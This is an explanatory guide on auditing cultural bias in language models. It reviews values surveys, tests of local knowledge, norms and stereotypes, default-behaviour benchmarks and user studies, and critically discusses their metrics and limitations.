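All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, this lean was only about a tenth smaller for models made in China. The items that contributed most included those on homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits. Five models never answered some items, such as the one on abortion, so the main comparison on this survey left them out.

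The moral questionnaire gives weaker evidence because it did not distinguish Chinese from American respondents well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the models leaned towards Americans by much more than that, so this flaw does not fully explain their lean.

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports that Western models consistently put "Autonomy" first, while Chinese models favour "Harmony". This finding and the previous one can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because this one compares models with each other and the previous one compares them with people. For example, on a scale from harmony (0) to autonomy (10), Chinese people might average 3, Americans 7, Chinese models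 6 and Western models 8. The Chinese models would then favour harmony more than the Western ones do, but still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

Chinese models also differ from one another. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on the dimensions of national culture devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Alibaba's Qwen was close to the Chinese values on every dimension. DeepSeek resembled the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power, and it scored highest of all the models tested on indulgence. An auditor should therefore test each model separately instead of inferring its values from the developer's nationality.

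### Why some populations fit better

Haslett and colleagues suggest several reasons why Chinese models' answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents. Developers everywhere train on largely English web text and use similar methods. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Training models to be harmless could also contribute, since the models and Americans both rated statements about avoiding harm highly, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings.

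Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the pattern, because Chinese-developed Qwen models still favoured self-expression and the Arabic-adapted AceGPT showed no sign of Arab values. Their objection is weak because AceGPT had no valid position on the map and the researchers asked every question in English, which may have drawn out answers typical of English text. However, the language of the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Durmus and colleagues found that their model's answers stayed closer to American than to Russian opinion when they asked in Russian.

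In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) gave 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of 64 countries and territories. They then tested which of the five WEIRD traits (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) predicted a smaller distance when all five were considered together. National income per person was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of −0.47, meaning that richer countries tended to be closer to the model. Being Western came second at −0.32, and education, industry and democracy had no clear separate effect. When the prompt named the country, the model fitted major East Asian societies and Russia about as well as it fitted most Western countries.

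This result is a good reason to include poor countries in an audit, and not to treat Japan or South Korea as representative of the whole non-Western world. It is less convincing as a ranking of causes, because the five traits are strongly correlated, the sample covers only 64 places, and the evidence for a separate Western effect was only just significant. The study also used a single old model, because newer ones gave extreme probabilities and refused more questions.

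It is unclear why income should matter. Richer countries may supply more of the training text, but a country's number of internet users did not predict the fit. Internet freedom accounted for part of the link between income and fit, but it cannot explain why Russia and East Asia fit well, since their group did not have especially free internet.

Some countries may also be harder to match on any survey because their answers are unusual or vary widely from question to question. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) checks for this. For each of 85 societies, the study measured how far its answers were from the average of the others and how much they varied across 150 scenarios. It then tested whether a country's level of development still predicted the models' errors after those two properties were controlled for. An auditor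 should do the same before attributing a poor fit to poverty or missing text.

### From stated values to conduct

People's answers to values surveys are somewhat related to how they behave. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models, and later evidence supports their warning. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models often express different values in questionnaires than in open-ended conversation.

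*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements of the gap from earlier studies. In one study, the weight that models gave a value correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of actions expressing that value. In another, the correlation between stated values and choices in a donation task was below 0.3. A third compared models' questionnaire answers with how they completed descriptions of situations, and found a typical correlation of 0.04.

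Their own benchmark replaces survey items with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. The model may have to advise someone, act itself, choose on a person's behalf or judge what another person did. The ranking of the 20 models was fairly stable across these roles, but individual scores changed, and some models were several times as sensitive to the role as others. A model could favour obedience when judging a stranger and independence when giving advice. The benchmark has no human answers, so it can show that one model favours a value more than another does, but not which population either model resembles.

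A survey audit directly measures how a model answers questions of opinion. That matters if students ask a chatbot whether divorce is justifiable, or if a company uses a model to simulate survey respondents. For an advice product, the results can help the auditor choose what to test next. If a model's answers about duties to parents differ sharply from those of Nigerian respondents, the auditor should test it on realistic family dilemmas and have Nigerian readers score a sample of the advice.

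## Testing knowledge of daily life, social norms and stereotypes

Unlike survey questions, many questions about daily life have right answers, at least within one country. If you ask Chinese people which benefit employees value most, a common answer is "five insurances and one fund", a package of social insurance and housing savings. A model that doesn't account for this will give poor advice to someone in China who is thinking of leaving a job. Auditors test such knowledge by asking local people the question first and then comparing the model's answer with theirs.

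### Asking every country the same questions

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions 500 questions, including the one about employee benefits. At least two people from each place had suggested questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, and native speakers translated the rest. Five local people then answered each question in their own words, each giving up to three answers. If someone didn't know, the researchers asked another person. Local reviewers removed nonsensical answers and merged those that meant the same thing.

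BLEnD counts a model's answer as correct if it contains any answer that a local person gave. A model's score for a country is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two versions of the prompt. Questions that three or more people couldn't answer are ignored. BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version in English, in which the wrong options are mostly other countries' answers. DiSCo, a later test of default behaviour, reuses BLEnD's questions.

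GPT-4 scored 83.2% on questions about the United States and 25.9% on questions about Ethiopia, a gap of 57.3 points. The Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, and the score rose to 46.0% when they were asked in English, so about 20 points of the gap came from the model's weak Amharic. For northern Nigeria, however, GPT-4 scored 45.9% in Hausa and only 37.7% in English, the lowest English score for any place. Auditors should test in both English and the local language, since people may use either.

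The scoring rule favours places where people gave more varied answers. Questions about the United States averaged 4.4 accepted answers and those about Ethiopia 2.6, so a guess about the United States was more likely to match one. This probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-4 scored 81% on South Korea, which had only 2.8 accepted answers per question, and 49% on Assam in India, which had 4.7. A more serious weakness is that in eight of the 16 places the same five people supplied all the answers. The five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and the five people from Assam were all women.

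### Letting local people choose the questions

BLEnD's shared questions make countries easier to compare, but they leave out customs found in only one place. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead built *CulturalBench* from customs that people suggested from their own experience, such as reserving seats with packets of tissues in Singapore. An AI assistant turned each custom into an English question with four options, which the contributor could then revise to make it harder for a model. The finished test has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions.

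Chiu and colleagues had five people from the relevant place check each question, and kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This removed almost half of the more than 3,000 questions. The rule protects the test from one person's mistake, but it also removes customs that people in a country disagree about or that only a minority knows. Because people in England might not know Welsh customs, the researchers gave questions about those customs to people living in Wales.

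The test has an easy version and a hard one. The easy version is multiple choice, and OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on it, close to the human score of 92.4%. However, a program that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40.4%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. In the hard version, the model judges each of the four options true or false and has to get all four right. Guessing would score 6.25% on this version, and o1's score fell to about 61%.

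Models did especially badly when a question had several correct answers. When asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model may accept chopsticks but reject spoons. On the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with several. They averaged highest on questions about North America (57.9%) and lowest on questions about the Middle East and West Asia (37.8%).

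### Translated exams and local exams

Developers often test a model's knowledge in other languages by translating MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so a test in Hindi may still include questions about American law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe.

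The ranking of models also changed when Singh and colleagues scored them only on the culturally sensitive questions. A model's overall MMLU rank is therefore a poor guide for a developer choosing one for India. Its rank on the culturally sensitive questions is not much better, because so many of those questions are about the West.

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoided translation by collecting 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages. The exams include school tests, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving tests. Exam authorities had already set the answers, so native speakers only had to check that the researchers' software had copied the questions correctly. A model's score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions it gets right.

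On a sample of 22,635 exam questions, GPT-4o averaged about 77%. It scored 92.4% in Estonian and Macedonian but 50.9% in Belarusian. The exams differ in difficulty, which probably explains much of the variation. GPT-4o scored only 66.9% in German, even though German has far more text online than Macedonian.

Comparing results within each language is more reliable. Romanou and colleagues compared exams on a region's own history with exams on general history from the same region. GPT-4o did better on general history in every language they could test except Telugu, which suggests that the model lacked local knowledge as well as language skill.

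A model can also lose marks for the form of its answer. When GPT-4o could write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its score rose by 17.2 points in Uzbek but hardly changed in many other languages. In the languages with the largest gains, it had often used up the 50 tokens explaining the context before it could answer.

### Judging conduct

A model may know a custom but fail to recognise when someone breaks it. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 2,633 short scenes based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "neutral" to whether this was acceptable. For Egypt the right answer is "no" because, according to the source, guests should leave a little food.

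When the researchers named only the country, the three best models scored 51% to 56%, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort, raised their scores to 59% to 63%. When the researchers supplied the rule itself, GPT-4 scored 87.6% and people scored 95.6%. Most of GPT-4's errors therefore seem to come from not knowing or not recalling the rule, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage on scenes it had written.

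The right answers all come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members. Rao and colleagues had workers from the United States, Mexico and India check a sample of scenes against the Atlas. This confirmed that the scenes matched their source, but did not test whether the source was right about current norms, such as whether Egyptians today would mind an empty plate. Some "neutral" labels are also debatable. In a Mexican scene, Alex shares lunch with an unexpected visitor, and the right answer is "neutral" because the rule supplied is about complimenting food, though "yes" seems just as reasonable.

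The stronger models did better on scenes from English-speaking countries than on scenes from African and Islamic countries, while some weaker models did badly on all of them. Larger models and better training helped most with English-speaking and European norms, so average scores can rise even as the gap between regions widens.

### When a high average hides a failing group

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for an advice service in five countries. It asks each model 200 questions about daily life in each country.

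| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Country E | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 46% | 82% | 46% | 48 points |
| Model 2 | 82% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 76% | 79% | 76% | 6 points |

Model 1's average is (94 + 92 + 90 + 88 + 46) ÷ 5 = 82%. Its worst-group score is 46%, and the gap between its best and worst groups is 94 − 46 = 48 points. A company that looked only at the average would choose Model 1, which gives people in Country E wrong answers more than half the time.

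The average can hide even more if the countries have different numbers of questions. If Country E supplied only 5% of the questions and the other four shared the rest equally, Model 1's average would rise to about 89% even if its score in each country stayed the same. The gap can also mislead, because a model can close it by getting worse in Country A. The auditor should therefore report every group's score alongside the average, the worst-group score and the gap.

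On BLEnD's local-language questions, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had nearly the same average score across 16 places, at 67.5% and 66.1%. Both scored lowest on Ethiopia, but Claude's score of 35.4% was nearly ten points higher than GPT-4's.

Worst-group scores are reliable only if each group has enough questions. CulturalBench has an average of 38 questions per country or region. If a model would get half of all possible questions about a country right, its score on 38 of them could easily fall between 34% and 66%. With 45 such groups, the lowest score will probably reflect an unlucky selection of questions as well as the model's weaker knowledge of that group. The auditor can combine neighbouring countries, though this hides differences between them, or write more questions for the groups on which the model seems to do worst and test it on those groups again.

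Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation practices obscure failures on rare knowledge in general. The scores above are a baseline from models released by early 2025 and do not describe current models. Averages have probably risen since then, but only a new test with separate scores for each group can show whether the worst-served groups have caught up.

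### Stereotype tests

A stereotype test checks whether a model draws conclusions about people based on their group. BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, has about 58,000 questions based on stereotypes familiar in the United States. The courthouse question about Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh comes from this test, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions of the questions add the missing fact to test whether a model fails to use evidence that contradicts a stereotype.

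For questions that don't give enough information to answer, BBQ's bias score combines how often the model guesses with how often its guesses match the stereotype. Suppose a model is given 100 such questions, correctly declines to choose in 80 and names a person in 20. If 15 of those 20 choices match the stereotype, the lean is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, where 0 means no lean and 1 means that every choice matches. Multiplying by the error rate of 0.2 gives a bias score of 0.1. A model that rarely guesses can therefore score close to zero even if its guesses lean heavily towards stereotypes, so the auditor should report both the lean and the bias score.

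BBQ focuses on the United States, so it can miss stereotypes that matter elsewhere. In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) asked 107 volunteers in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal what stereotypes they knew about gender, age, profession, ethnicity and religion. The volunteers supplied 1,163, many about groups that American tests rarely cover, such as the Igbo, Luo and Serer. The researchers expanded these into more than 5,000 pairs of a stereotype and its opposite, using a language model and human checks.

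The test measures how often a model prefers the stereotype in each pair, so a score of 0.5 would mean no overall preference. Nine of the 11 models, released between 2019 and 2024, significantly preferred the stereotypes, with scores between 0.63 and 0.78. These scores are not comparable with BBQ's because the tests measure different things. The scores also combine harmful stereotypes with flattering ones. For example, one volunteer wrote that people from Senegal are welcoming, and preferring this to the opposite is not obviously a fault in a model, so auditors should score negative stereotypes separately.

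The community volunteers were not a representative sample. About 68% were from Nigeria and only 11%, or about a dozen people, were from Senegal. Le Beux and colleagues recruited through social media and personal contacts, so most volunteers lived in well-connected urban areas. Stereotypes common in rural Senegal could easily be missing.

### Does a quiz reduce culture to trivia?

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues object that many culture tests reduce culture to fixed facts, treat a country as a single culture and overlook disagreement within it. Anthropologists study how people use, bend and argue about customs in particular situations. A test that asks for the usual birthday food in a country cannot measure this, and a model could learn all the answers without understanding how any particular family treats its customs.

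CulturalBench's agreement rule clearly illustrates the problem because it removes questions on which people in a country differ. NormAd comes closer to what the anthropologists want because it describes people acting in a situation, but it still applies one rule to a whole country. Sahu and colleagues suggest that models may do better on trivia-style tests than on tests of preferences or social situations because most cultural content in their training data is factual. If so, a high quiz score will tend to overstate how well a model handles real conversations.

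Missing facts can still harm people, such as a patient or tenant who relies on a wrong answer. GPT-4o averaged about 71% on INCLUDE's Greek questions but scored 54.1% on those from medical licensing exams. Badhe and colleagues report that models which do well on standard bar exams often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures.

The anthropologists' criticism gives auditors good reason not to treat a high score as proof of cultural competence, but little reason to ignore a low one. Auditors can also make the questions less like trivia by writing realistic requests that depend on the fact being tested. Instead of asking which benefit Chinese employees value most, an auditor could write a request from an eldest child in Chengdu who asks whether to leave a job and move abroad. Local readers would then check whether the answer mentions what happens to the insurance and the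 housing fund.

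## Measuring what a model does when no culture is named

When no country is named, the question "What do people usually have for breakfast?" has no single right answer. Toast, porridge and soy milk are all reasonable, so an auditor learns very little from one answer. But if a model answers hundreds of such questions and keeps choosing the food, holidays and family habits of the same few countries, the pattern shows its default behaviour. The auditor compares that pattern with a reference distribution, as in the example of the wedding stories.

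A model's output is skewed when it departs from the reference distribution. The skew becomes a harm when it leaves somebody worse off, for instance by giving them a wrong answer or poorer service, or by changing their writing in ways they did not want. Tests that give the model a free choice mostly show skew. To claim harm, an auditor usually has to study ordinary tasks and the people who use the model.

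### Asking the model to pick a place

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested eight models on Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ), a set of 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?" and "What traditional dances exist?" GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers reviewed them and produced versions in 24 languages. Each prompt told the model to be brief and to choose the place itself. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five places mentioned in each answer, and was 98% accurate in a hand check of 264 answers. Most of the eight models were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

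The models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The rate ranged from about 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. The prompt's language made an even larger difference. The table gives mentions per 100 questions, summed across all eight models.

| Prompt language | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States | No usable place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
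| English | 31 | 27 | 19 | 2 |
| Chinese | 48 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Russian | 36 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| French | 56 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Korean | 59 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Hausa | 51 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31 |

(The American mentions in English also count towards the 31.)

Choosing a country where people speak the user's language is a sensible guess, and it may not be a bias when judged against each country's share of users. It can still favour one country over others that share the language. Brazil received about 80% of the own-country mentions in Portuguese, close to its share of the world's Portuguese speakers. France received 78% of those in French, although the world has more than four times as many French speakers as France has people. A user in Senegal who asks in French will therefore usually read about France.

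When the models chose a country where the prompt's language is not official, Japan came first with 13,261 mentions and the United States second with 9,518. India and China had about 3,900 each. This comparison is slightly unfair to the United States, because it excludes American mentions in English but includes Japan's 2,893 mentions in English. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 against 8,782, and each country leads in 11 languages. Two of the eight models also preferred the United States overall, so the paper's title overstates the result. The United States led Japan on geography, economics, politics and history.

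CROQ shows a clear skew, but it does not show that the skew leaves anyone worse off. Users rarely tell a chatbot to choose a country. A model told to do so may pick a place that many people have written about as culturally distinctive, which would help explain Japan's position.

### Measuring how evenly the choices are spread

Lists of country counts are hard to compare across models, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also calculated entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the options. If p is the share of answers that name a particular country, then:

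entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The table applies this to four invented models.

| | Japan | United States | India | Ethiopia | Entropy | Entropy ÷ maximum for four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Model C | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Model D | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

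For Model B, Japan's share is 0.5, and log₂ of 0.5 is −1, so Japan contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The United States contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and India and Ethiopia contribute 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 each. The total is 1.75. The maximum for four countries is 2, which occurs when the model names them equally often, so dividing by 2 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models B and C have the same entropy even though one favours Japan and the other Ethiopia, so entropy doesn't show which country a skew favours. Model D never names India or Ethiopia, but it scores a perfect 1 if the auditor divides its entropy by the maximum for the two countries it did name. CROQ's entropy measures evenness across the places a model named, so it needs to be read alongside the number of those places.

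Command R had the highest average entropy of the eight models, at 0.59, and named the most places. It also gave no usable place for 15% of the questions, and an auditor should report that share alongside the entropy. Averaged over the models, entropy was 0.69 in English and 0.10 in Hausa. The Hausa figure is low largely because the answers concentrate on countries where people speak Hausa, which Hausa speakers may well prefer. Higher entropy is an improvement only if the reference distribution is fairly even.

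### Choosing between four ordinary answers

Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, tested models' defaults without asking them to name a country. They took questions from BLEnD, the test of daily life described earlier, and reworded them to remove any mention of a place. The test has 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question has four options, drawn from four of 12 cultures, and the model isn't told which culture each option comes from. The options for the breakfast question are eggs (the United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the United Kingdom).

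The researchers tested six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. They ran every question with the options in four orders, because models can be biased toward a particular letter. They also varied how much the prompt revealed about the user.

| What the prompt adds | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | British and American options received 35% of choices |
| The user's location | Models chose that location's option 43% to 57% of the time |
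| The location, and that the user wants something locally appropriate | Models chose that location's option 50% to 66% of the time |
| A fact about each option, but no location | The shares barely changed |

Some cultures appeared among the options more often than others, so a simple count of choices would favour them. Arora and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of times a model chose a culture's option by the number of times that option appeared. They then divide each rate by the sum of all the rates, so that the shares add up to 100%.

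| | Appearances | Times chosen | Simple share | Rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture A | 120 | 72 | 48% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Culture B | 80 | 48 | 32% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Culture C | 100 | 30 | 20% | 0.3 | 20% |

The rates add up to 1.5, so Culture A's corrected share is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 40%. The simple count makes A look more popular than B, but the model chose each of them 60% of the time when it was an option. The correction doesn't account for which options appeared together, so C's share would still be too low if its options appeared mostly beside very popular ones.

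With no context, the corrected shares were 18.2% for the United Kingdom and 17.0% for the United States, about twice the 8.3% that each culture would have if all were treated equally. China, South Korea and Spain each had between 9% and 10%. Ethiopia and northern Nigeria had 3.0% each.

The skew is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Toast and eggs are common breakfasts in many countries, so a model that chooses them may be giving the most widespread answer to a question about what "people" eat. The researchers also set the models to always give their most probable answer, so a model that rates toast only slightly more probable than the other options chooses it every time. Users of an ordinary chatbot would see more variety. The options also come from BLEnD's small and unrepresentative groups of respondents.

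Adding a fact about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java, hardly changed the choices. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the default is deeply entrenched. However, the facts gave no reason to prefer one place to another, so a model that interpreted them correctly could reasonably have kept its original answer.

### Does naming the user's location help?

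Telling the models the user's location raised the share of matching choices well above the 25% expected from guessing, and asking for something locally appropriate raised it further. With both in the prompt, the models chose the matching option an average of 60% of the time across the 12 cultures, but only about 41% of the time for users in northern Nigeria, 49% for Ethiopia and 55% for Assam.

This result is closer to a measure of harm than the default shares are, because the user asked for a local answer and often gets another country's. Missing knowledge may be part of the cause, since a model that lacks information about what people in Kano eat can't pick it out of four options.

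Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting widens the gap between cultures. They compare the four cultures that the models chose most often by default with the three they chose least often. Across the six models, the average gap between the two groups ranged from 10 to 12 points without context, and from 15 to 19 points when the prompt included the location and the request.

These two sets of figures seem to be on different scales. The first gives corrected shares, which add up to 100% across 12 cultures. The second seems to give the percentage of requests that the models followed. If it gave shares too, the four favoured cultures would have received more than 60% of all choices, which is unlikely because the prompts requested every culture at similar rates and the models usually complied. Corrected shares average 8.3%, while a typical option out of four has a 25% chance of being chosen,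 so tripling the default gap makes the two gaps roughly comparable. The default gap is then about 30 points, and the gap after prompting is about 17. Naming the location therefore seems to have narrowed the gap, but it remains substantial.

A model with a weak cultural default will not necessarily adapt when asked. GPT-5.4 Nano favoured British and American options less strongly than DeepSeek V3.2 did, but it followed only half of the requests for a local choice, the lowest rate of the six models. An auditor should report the strength of the default and the rate of adaptation separately.

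### Why the two tests rank countries differently

Japan leads CROQ but isn't one of the 12 cultures in DiSCo. The United Kingdom's results are more puzzling, since it came first in DiSCo but received only about 3 mentions per 100 questions in CROQ's English version.

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results, because both tests included versions of DeepSeek V3.2. In CROQ, it named Japan about twice as often as the United States, excluding own-country mentions. In DiSCo, its choices were the most concentrated of the six models. The tests also differ in subject matter, since CROQ includes politics, history and the economy.

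A more likely reason is that the tests measure different kinds of default. CROQ makes the model name a place as an example of a culture. DiSCo asks what people usually do and hides where each option comes from, so the model picks the option it treats as most ordinary. A model could pick toast as an ordinary breakfast yet never name Britain when asked for a country with interesting food. If this is right, the models treat British and American habits as normal life and Japan as a culture worth describing. Neither study tested this directly, but an auditor could by giving the same model the same breakfast question in both formats.

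DiSCo's format is closer to the real risk for an advice product, because people who ask for advice don't expect the model to name a country. CROQ's format is more relevant to a product that writes lessons or travel articles.

The default can also vary by subject. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write 600 metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. Some prompts named one of five countries and others named none. The researchers converted each metaphor to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between them. For each subject, they compared how close the metaphors written with no country named were to those for the United States and to those for each of the other four countries, making 20 comparisons. The default was significantly closer to the United States in six, mostly for time and death, and to the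 other country in two. The remaining 12, including all four about family, showed no significant difference.

Naming a country sometimes made the writing more repetitive. When Chang and colleagues asked the model for metaphors about death associated with India, 17 of the 20 responses described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky. The image comes from Indian philosophy, so it is not a mistake. But 20 Indian writers who received this metaphor from the model would produce much more uniform work than 20 who didn't.

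### Judging identical sentences about different countries

Companies also use language models to classify text, for example to flag a supplier as risky. These tasks usually have a right answer, so a cultural preference can cause errors. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences with enough evidence to determine the label, then changed only the name. One sentence describes a policy roadmap whose funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification". The model should label this "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

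The audit covers countries, companies and politicians, with about 1,000 artificial sentences for each of 12 tasks. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models on these sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the prompt, which produced 1.9 billion data points. To check whether the artificial sentences were realistic enough, they repeated part of the test with names inserted into real news, tweets and financial text. For the two models in their main comparison, bias scores from real and artificial text correlated at 0.74 to 0.98.

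Western industrialised countries scored 0.277 on average and countries of the Global South −0.053, where 0 is the average for all countries. Sweden had the highest score (0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). Western companies also scored higher than those from the Global South, though the difference was much smaller. Russian and Chinese prompts produced weaker biases than English ones, but in the same direction.

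Elbouanani and colleagues standardise the scores for each sentence across all countries, so a bias score measures how far a country is from the average, not how often the model gets the label wrong. Suppose a model's credibility scores run from −1 to 1, and for one sentence they average −0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If Sweden receives −0.89, its bias score is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, which looks large even though the model has labelled the sentence "not credible" for every country.

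The audit is therefore strong evidence that names influence judgements they should not affect, but weaker evidence of how many decisions change as a result. To establish harm, an auditor should count the labels that flip when the name changes, because a supplier can lose a contract over a flipped label.

### Rewriting people's English

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured how much Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English survives when a language model polishes a text. They listed 108 expressions typical of the three varieties, such as "do the needful" in India and the particle "lah" in Singapore, and found 624 uses of them in a collection of emails, social media posts and news articles. Five small open models then rewrote each text to make it "more professional & grammatically correct".

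The models removed 53% of the expressions overall. They removed 37% of distinctive words, 56% of grammatical constructions such as "discuss about", and 71.5% of politeness markers, for example by changing "Respected sir" to "Hello". The paper's headline figure is much lower, about 10%. That average seems to include texts that contained none of the expressions, counted as 0% removal, although the paper's definition excludes them.

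Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%, but Navneet and colleagues describe rewrites that keep the word "kindly" and lose the respect for rank it conveys in Indian English.

This study shows that rewriting removes local expressions, but not that it removes them more often than other expressions. The list contains no American expressions, so it is unknown whether the models would have replaced half of those too. The users in this scenario had asked for a more professional text, and some would welcome the changes, especially in an email to a foreign client, while others would be annoyed to find that they had greeted a senior official with "Hello". The researchers did not ask any speakers of the three varieties what they thought of the changes, so the harm is plausible but unproven. An auditor could test for it by showing people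 both versions and asking which they would send.

### Stories and interviews

A model can include local names and food in a story and still use the same plot everywhere. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) tested this on three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short pieces, and Rathore measured how similar the pieces were to translated originals and to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

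For both models and all three traditions, the new pieces were more similar to originals from their own tradition than to those from the other two. Claude's Tamil pieces, for example, had a similarity of 0.60 to Tamil originals and 0.41 to the rest. But each model's pieces from different traditions resembled one another, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66, and Rathore concludes that the models partly flatten the differences between the traditions.

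That conclusion depends on how similar the original traditions are to one another by the same measure, which the study does not report. If Rajasthani and Bengali originals also scored 0.65, the models would not have flattened anything. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced pieces less like the originals than English prompts did, but the originals were in English translation, which probably put those pieces at a disadvantage.

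Two larger studies that Rathore summarises are more persuasive. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all shared one plot, in which the main character settles a small dispute in the community by returning to tradition. In the other, TALES, 108 people from 71 Indian regions checked 540 stories about Indian identities and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. The models answered about 77% of factual questions on the same material correctly in English, so their stories often failed to reflect information they could give when asked directly. The shared plot is a skew, while the misrepresentations are errors that could mislead readers who don't know the region.

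Generated text can also place the writer inside or outside a culture. In an interview about a festival, an insider might ask how the guest's family is celebrating this year, while an outsider might ask what the festival is. *InsideOut* (2025) reports a test in which five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote interview scripts set in ten cultures, and a judge labelled each script as an insider's or an outsider's. All five models wrote overwhelmingly as insiders when the setting was the United States, and more often as outsiders for less-represented cultures. The prompts named the culture but not the writer's position, so the test still measured a default. A broadcaster in a less-represented country would have to rewrite scripts more often than an American broadcaster would, for example when a script explains the country's own festivals to a local audience.

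### Effects on the people who use the model

An experiment can test whether a skewed default changes what people do. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly gave some of them writing suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey as people typed, and pressing tab accepted them. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

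The suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. They also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. According to Rathore's summary, the similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, and the Americans barely moved towards the Indian style. Agarwal and colleagues found that the suggestions affected not only which foods or celebrities the Indians chose but also how they described their own festivals, which they did more as a foreigner would.

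Writers were randomly assigned to receive suggestions, so this experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the audits of text alone. The smaller productivity gain is a harm because the tool helped Indian users less. The change in style is harder to judge, but these writers had not asked for it, unlike people who ask a chatbot to make an email more professional. The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing without suggestions, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the experiment is worth repeating with a current one.

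A closer cultural fit between user and model may also improve some kinds of work. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied people doing creative tasks with ChatGPT or ErnieBot, a Chinese chatbot. People whose culture matched the model's produced more useful, but not more original, solutions to local problems. Matching made no difference on global problems. A field study based on reports from employees and their supervisors gave the same results.

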